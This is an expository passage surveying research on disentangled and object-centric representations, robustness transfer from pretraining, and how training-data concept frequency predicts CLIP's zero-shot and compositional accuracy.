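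Sparse changes between video frames reveal which axes match the true factors. If an animal usually moves sideways or changes size, but seldom does much of both at once, most large changes run along one axis. If the axes were rotated so that each mixed position and size, the same changes would run diagonally, which would contradict the sparse pattern. Klindt and colleagues proved that a model that matches the distribution of frame pairs recovers the factors up to their order and signs. Their proof requires the factors to vary independently and the model to assume the correct degree of sparsity. Real videos violate the first condition, since an animal walking toward the camera changes both its position and its apparent size.

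The method still helped on outlines of pedestrians from driving videos. With frames 0.15 seconds apart, the average correlation between the true factors and their matching numbers in the representation was 79.6 percent, against 67.6 and 58.5 percent for two rival methods. On simple shapes that followed motions measured in real videos, it scored 49.1 percent and had no clear advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues later applied contrastive learning to the pedestrian outlines, and the right assumption about motion made a large difference. With frames 0.05 seconds apart, contrastive learning scored 77.1 percent when the loss assumed sparse changes and 58.3 percent when it assumed Gaussian ones.

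### Scenes with several objects

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made assumptions about the generator instead of the factors. They gave each object its own group of factors, called a slot, and required the generator to have two properties. Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. Irreducibility means that the parts of an object share information, so the object can't be split into independent pieces. For example, an ostrich's head and legs both depend on the ostrich's position.

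Under these assumptions, a model recovers the slots if it can reconstruct every image and its own generator is also compositional. The recovered slots may be in a different order, and each may differ from the true slot by an invertible transformation. The result holds even when objects are statistically dependent, for example when a coffee cup makes a table more likely.

Brady and colleagues tested the theory on three existing kinds of model, using images of two to four simple shapes. Models generally separated the objects better when they reconstructed images more accurately and came closer to compositionality. The theory does not yet cover images in which several objects affect the same pixel. This happens with reflections, translucent objects and the edges where one object hides another, such as a wire fence in front of an ostrich.

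### Robustness inherited from pretraining

A representation may contain the factors a task needs and still change sharply under attack. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, the project on which Sharma was senior author, studied a common arrangement called linear probing. Engineers keep a pretrained encoder g fixed and train only a linear layer W for the new task. On any set of images, the average extra loss under attack is at most

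L(W) · C · average of max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂,

where δ is a change to the input within the threat model. L(W) measures the size of the layer's weights, and C limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change. The last factor is the encoder's sensitivity, the largest shift an attacker can cause in the representation, averaged over images. Engineers can estimate it without labels before they train anything for the new task.

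The researchers used an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet, where its sensitivity was 1.27, and applied it to three other datasets.

| New dataset | Sensitivity | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (scenes) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

The collapse on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST was predictable from sensitivity but not from ordinary accuracy. Nern and colleagues attribute it to the difference between ImageNet photographs and tiny pictures enlarged to the same size. The bound is only an upper limit, so high sensitivity doesn't prove that a classifier will fail. The researchers also derived a test that certifies individual images as robust. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100, it certified 13.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images, although 42.2 percent withstood the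 attack.

The theory does not cover finetuning, in which engineers also adjust the encoder. Finetuning the CIFAR-100 encoder for CIFAR-10 raised ordinary accuracy from 70.9 to 94.2 percent but cut accuracy under attack from 42.2 to 3.9 percent. Finetuning the ImageNet encoder raised accuracy under attack from 15.8 to 38.4 percent.

Later work supports the general idea that robustness can carry over from pretraining to later tasks. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) found in experiments that linear probing preserved a pretrained model's robustness significantly better than other standard ways of finetuning. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, for a simplified network, that a model can minimize the ordinary pretraining loss and still give fragile results on a later task. Adversarial pretraining can produce features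 whose robustness carries over to the later task.

### Values and combinations missing from training

The identifiability theorems cover only the training distribution, so they give no guarantee for factor values missing from it. If no ostrich in the training pictures faced west, two encoders could represent all of those pictures identically, and so have the same loss, yet represent a west-facing ostrich differently.

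Experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested 17 learning methods on images with known factors after withholding some values or combinations from training. All the methods struggled, including those trained with the true factors as labels. But when only one factor took an unfamiliar value, the models could usually still infer the others. Even on familiar data, Locatello and colleagues found no sign that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed to learn a new task, a benefit its supporters had expected.

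New combinations of familiar values are a more hopeful case, because the structure of the generator can fill the gaps. Suppose a picture contains an ostrich in one of ten positions and a vacuum cleaner in one of ten others, which makes 100 combinations. If the picture is simply the sum of the two objects' contributions, then

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀),

where a and b are the two positions and a₀ and b₀ are fixed reference positions. The ten pictures with the vacuum cleaner at b₀ and the ten with the ostrich at a₀ have one picture in common, so 19 pictures determine the other 81.

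This calculation shows only how to draw the new combinations. A model must also recognize them, and its encoder may fail on pictures unlike those in training. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model generalizes to new combinations if its generator is additive in this way and its encoder correctly reads the new combinations that the generator draws. Engineers can train for the second condition by training the encoder on such pictures from the model's own generator.

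Addition describes scenes poorly when objects hide or reflect each other. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) relax the requirement of additivity. They allow different objects to interact, provided that the parts of a single object interact in more complex ways, and prove that a model can then recover the objects and handle new combinations of them. Such conditions are hard to check on ordinary photographs because, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, nobody has access to the true factors that generated the images.

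## 2024 to 2026: training-data frequency and the meaning of zero-shot accuracy

Since 2024, Sharma and colleagues have predicted where CLIP and similar models succeed by counting how many training images show a given concept, such as an ostrich. Researchers can count concepts in ordinary photographs even though nobody can list the true factors behind the images. Sharma and colleagues found that accuracy on a concept rises by a roughly constant amount each time its number of training samples grows tenfold.

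### How the researchers counted concepts

Udandarao and colleagues collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests. Seventeen of the tests involved classifying images, two involved matching images with captions, and eight involved generating images from text. A concept was either a category name, such as a species of fish, or a noun in a test caption or prompt. The researchers counted the pretraining samples for each concept in three steps.

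1. They searched the captions, reducing words to their dictionary form so that "ostriches" counted as "ostrich". For a name of several words, such as "tropical kingbird", the caption had to contain them all.
2. They ran an image-tagging model called RAM++ on the pictures, with a short description of each concept written by GPT-4. A picture counted if the model gave at least a 70 percent probability that the concept was present.
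3. They kept only the samples that both searches had found.

The last step was necessary because web captions often describe something other than the picture. In LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million picture-caption pairs, the picture and caption shared no concept in 5.3 percent of pairs. In YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the figure was 36.5 percent. The researchers also checked 200 random pairs from each dataset by hand and found similar rates, 7 percent and 40.5 percent.

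They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were CLIP models, each trained on one of four datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. The other 24 were image generators, for which the researchers used a fifth dataset, LAION-Aesthetics.

### The log-linear trend

For the CLIP models, the relation was approximately

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(frequency),

where b is the number of percentage points gained from a tenfold increase in samples. To illustrate, suppose b is 10 and a model is 50 percent accurate on a concept with 1,000 samples. It would need 10,000 samples to reach 60 percent and 100,000 to reach 70 percent, which is 100 times as many as it started with. This is why the paper's title refers to "exponential data": equal steps in accuracy require the data to keep multiplying.

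The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for concepts grouped by frequency. The last column gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the four groups with at least one sample.

| Training data and network | 0 samples | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ViT-B-16 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 | 9.2 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.8 |
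| YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 7.2 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 6.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 (larger) | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 | 5.9 |

In every row, the correlation between these four averages and the logarithm of frequency is 0.98 or 0.99. The correlations can be this high because each average covers many concepts, and they are weak evidence of how well frequency predicts accuracy on any single concept. At a slope of 6 points, raising accuracy from 50 to 70 percent would take about 2,000 times as many samples.

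The evidence is weaker for image generators. Udandarao and colleagues relied mainly on automatic scores of how attractive a picture looks, and human ratings from an earlier benchmark showed inconsistent trends. They therefore asked six volunteers to judge Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures. The portraits were more accurate for people whose names appeared more often in the training captions.

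### Similar images and noisy counts

Models might be more accurate on common concepts only because a large training set is likely to contain near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million image-caption pairs. A model trained on the rest was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with concept frequency. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions, whose mix of concepts was deliberately made different from the web's.

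An earlier study of the same question, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), reported no significant loss of performance after a similar removal. The results may differ because the earlier study removed fewer pictures, only those more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training pictures were. Both results suggest that near-copies alone do not explain CLIP's success.

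Errors in the counts are a more serious concern. The models trained on LAION-400M were about as accurate on concepts with no counted samples as on those with one to ten. They may have learned the zero-count concepts from related ones, but the counting method could also have missed real examples. The researchers chose a strict threshold for the image tagger, accepting that it would miss some images, and left zero-count concepts out of their main analysis.

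Random errors would normally blur a trend instead of creating one. A systematic error could create one, for example if the tagger found more pictures of visually distinctive animals, which are also easy for CLIP to recognize. However, the trend also appeared when the researchers counted captions alone, without the tagger.

### Whether frequency causes accuracy

Even perfect counts of how often each concept appears in the training data would show only that frequency correlates with zero-shot accuracy. Common concepts may also be easier to recognize, since telling a dog from a car takes less detail than telling two warblers apart. To test for cause, researchers have to change the frequencies and train the model again.

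Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, grouped similar training images into clusters and drew relatively more from the small ones. They made each cluster's share of the training samples proportional to its size raised to the power 0.2. A cluster with a million images would normally supply 1,000 times as many samples as one with 1,000 images, but under this rule it supplies only about four times as many.

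They tested the models on "Let It Wag!", a set of rare concepts that Udandarao and colleagues had compiled. A model trained with ordinary random sampling got 36.2 percent right, and one trained for the same amount with the new weights got 46.5 percent. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose, from 66.2 to 69.2 percent.

This is good evidence that giving rare material a larger share of training improves accuracy on it. It doesn't confirm the log-linear formula, because the method often repeats the same rare pictures instead of adding new ones. Compared with training on a fixed random half of the data, rebalancing raised accuracy on bird species from 50.7 to 65.2 percent but lowered accuracy on car models from 83.7 to 74.7 percent.

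Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that CLIP's accuracy across individual ImageNet categories depended less on frequency than that of classifiers trained on labels, and that the correlation weakened as the training data grew. This is compatible with the table above, where the slope is smallest for LAION-400M. Frequency can predict average accuracy for a large group of concepts even when accuracy on many individual concepts differs from that average.

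Wen and colleagues traced part of CLIP's advantage to its training task. CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in the current batch, so a rare category does not compete with every common one at each step. When they trained an ordinary classifier with a random subset of the categories at each step, it also became less biased toward common ones.

They also cut some categories in a dataset of about 450,000 images to one training example or none. CLIP trained from scratch failed on those categories. It did much better with a text encoder taken from an existing CLIP model, but that encoder had already learned about the categories from a far larger dataset.

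### The "Let It Wag!" test

"Let It Wag!" contains about 130,000 pictures of 290 concepts among the rarest in LAION-400M, including the wormsnake and the A310 aircraft. Udandarao and colleagues collected pictures posted after January 2023 to reduce overlap with the training data, and checked the labels by hand. Half of the concepts had fewer than about 100 counted samples.

All 40 models tested did worse on these concepts than on ImageNet. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L-14 model fell from 75.5 to 45.3 percent, and the smallest drop among the strongest models was from 83.4 to 71.9 percent. Frequency probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the test contains many similar birds, snakes and aircraft that would be hard to tell apart however often they appeared in the training data.

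The gap was smaller for better models. Among the larger ones, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on "Let It Wag!". The choice of data also mattered, since two models that both scored 83.4 percent on ImageNet scored 71.9 and 67.3 percent on the rare concepts.

Recent progress has come partly from more efficient training. The best model from Liang and colleagues reached 52.0 percent after 299 GPU-hours of training, while an older model with the same type of image encoder, trained on LAION-400M, reached 39.1 percent after 10,736 GPU-hours. Both scored below the 71.9 percent that a much larger model reached in the original test, so rare concepts remain difficult for CLIP-type models, but not impossible.

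### New combinations of familiar objects

A model would need far less data if it could recognize any combination of objects it had learned separately. In the follow-up that Sharma co-led, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP could do this. They used samples from two standard collections of captioned photographs, choosing those whose combinations of familiar objects were missing from the pretraining data. CLIP had to find the photograph for a given caption, or the caption for a given photograph, and was counted as correct if the right answer was among its top ten.

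The researchers predicted success from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies,

(f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n),

which gives rare objects more influence than an ordinary average does. Suppose ostriches appear in 1,000,000 samples and a certain vacuum cleaner in 100. The geometric mean is 10,000. Another 9,900 pictures of the vacuum cleaner would raise it to 100,000, while the same number of ostrich pictures would leave it almost unchanged.

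CLIP models retrieved photographs about as well for new combinations of objects as for familiar ones, and retrieved captions slightly less well for new combinations. The models therefore generalized to combinations they had apparently never seen. However, their success in both tasks rose with the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies in the training data, so this ability is limited by how familiar each object is. A model trained on few images of wormsnakes will struggle with a wormsnake beside a vacuum cleaner, even if its training data included many vacuum cleaners.

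The test is also fairly lenient. Wiedemer and colleagues justify their formula by imagining a search engine that looks for one object and then filters the results for the other, without considering how the two relate. A model could therefore succeed without knowing whether the ostrich was in front of the vacuum cleaner or behind it. Some of the combinations may also have appeared in the training data, since captions often omit background objects. A scene with three objects counted as new even if every pair had appeared before.

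Other studies found that the combinations themselves matter. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used a measure called pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

which is positive when two concepts appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. CLIP was more accurate on pairs with higher values, even though the measure corrects for how common each concept is. The effect carried over to larger models that answer questions about images and use CLIP as a component, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 on two tests. This conflicts with the conclusion of Wiedemer and colleagues that CLIP learns an independent understanding of each object.

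Keeping track of which property belongs to which object is harder still. A model must, for example, distinguish a picture of a red cube and a blue ball from one of a blue cube and a red ball. Peng, Uselis and colleagues found in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* that accuracy fell steadily as the tests moved from pairings in the training data to entirely new ones.

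More varied training data can help models handle new combinations of attributes. For *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (2023), Sharma, Ian Berlot-Attwell and three others tested models that answer questions about images. They withheld some combinations of attributes, such as a material and a shape, from training and measured how much worse the models did on these than on familiar combinations. On complex questions, this gap levelled off instead of closing. The gap was smaller for types of attribute that had more varied combinations in training.

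*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* reached a related conclusion by training CLIP on controlled mixtures of image styles. The model needed a diverse mixture both to recognize objects in a new style and to recognize them in a style it had seen only with other objects. Engineers who want a model to handle new combinations therefore have reason to add varied examples, not just more of the same kind.

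### The dispute over "zero-shot"

Udandarao and colleagues concluded that CLIP's reported results are not zero-shot generalization, because the test concepts were often common in the training data. A possible objection is that they use an older, stricter meaning of "zero-shot" than CLIP's developers intended. In slides about their paper, Udandarao and colleagues reply that the meaning changed as training sets became too large to inspect.

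Both uses are legitimate, but they measure different things. If a model has a high zero-shot score in the newer sense, the wildlife park can use it to sort its pictures without labelling thousands of them first. The park can't infer from that score how well the model will do on an animal that rarely appears on the web.

Diminishing returns are normal when engineers scale up training, so the shape of the curve is largely unsurprising. The study's contribution is showing that many individual concepts are scarce even in an enormous dataset. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets, and concept frequencies were similar across datasets, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.97. Collecting more web data would therefore mostly add examples of concepts that are already common.

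Collecting enough data for one rare concept can also be easier than the word "exponential" suggests. Raising a concept from 100 samples to 10,000 takes 9,900 new pictures, a small addition to a dataset of 400 million. The difficulty is knowing in advance which of the many rare concepts a user will need.

### How far the result reaches in 2026

The study's experiments support a link between training-data frequency and accuracy in CLIP-type models and, less firmly, in the image generators of the time. Some readers drew the broader conclusion that generative AI would soon stop improving, which the experiments don't support. Wen and colleagues point to research suggesting that language models also do worse on facts that were rare in training, but a link between frequency and accuracy does not limit what better methods can achieve.

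Wiedemer, Li and colleagues showed in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that Google's Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges, simulate the use of tools and solve mazes without being explicitly trained for those tasks. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes other work in which video models outlined anatomical structures in CT scans. These results show that one general training task can produce many abilities, but they don't contradict the frequency trend. Contradicting it would require counting how often similar material appeared in the training videos.

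Mathematics is a clearer example of models succeeding beyond their training data. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so their solutions could not have been in the training data. The frequency study therefore does not show that AI models only repeat what they have seen.
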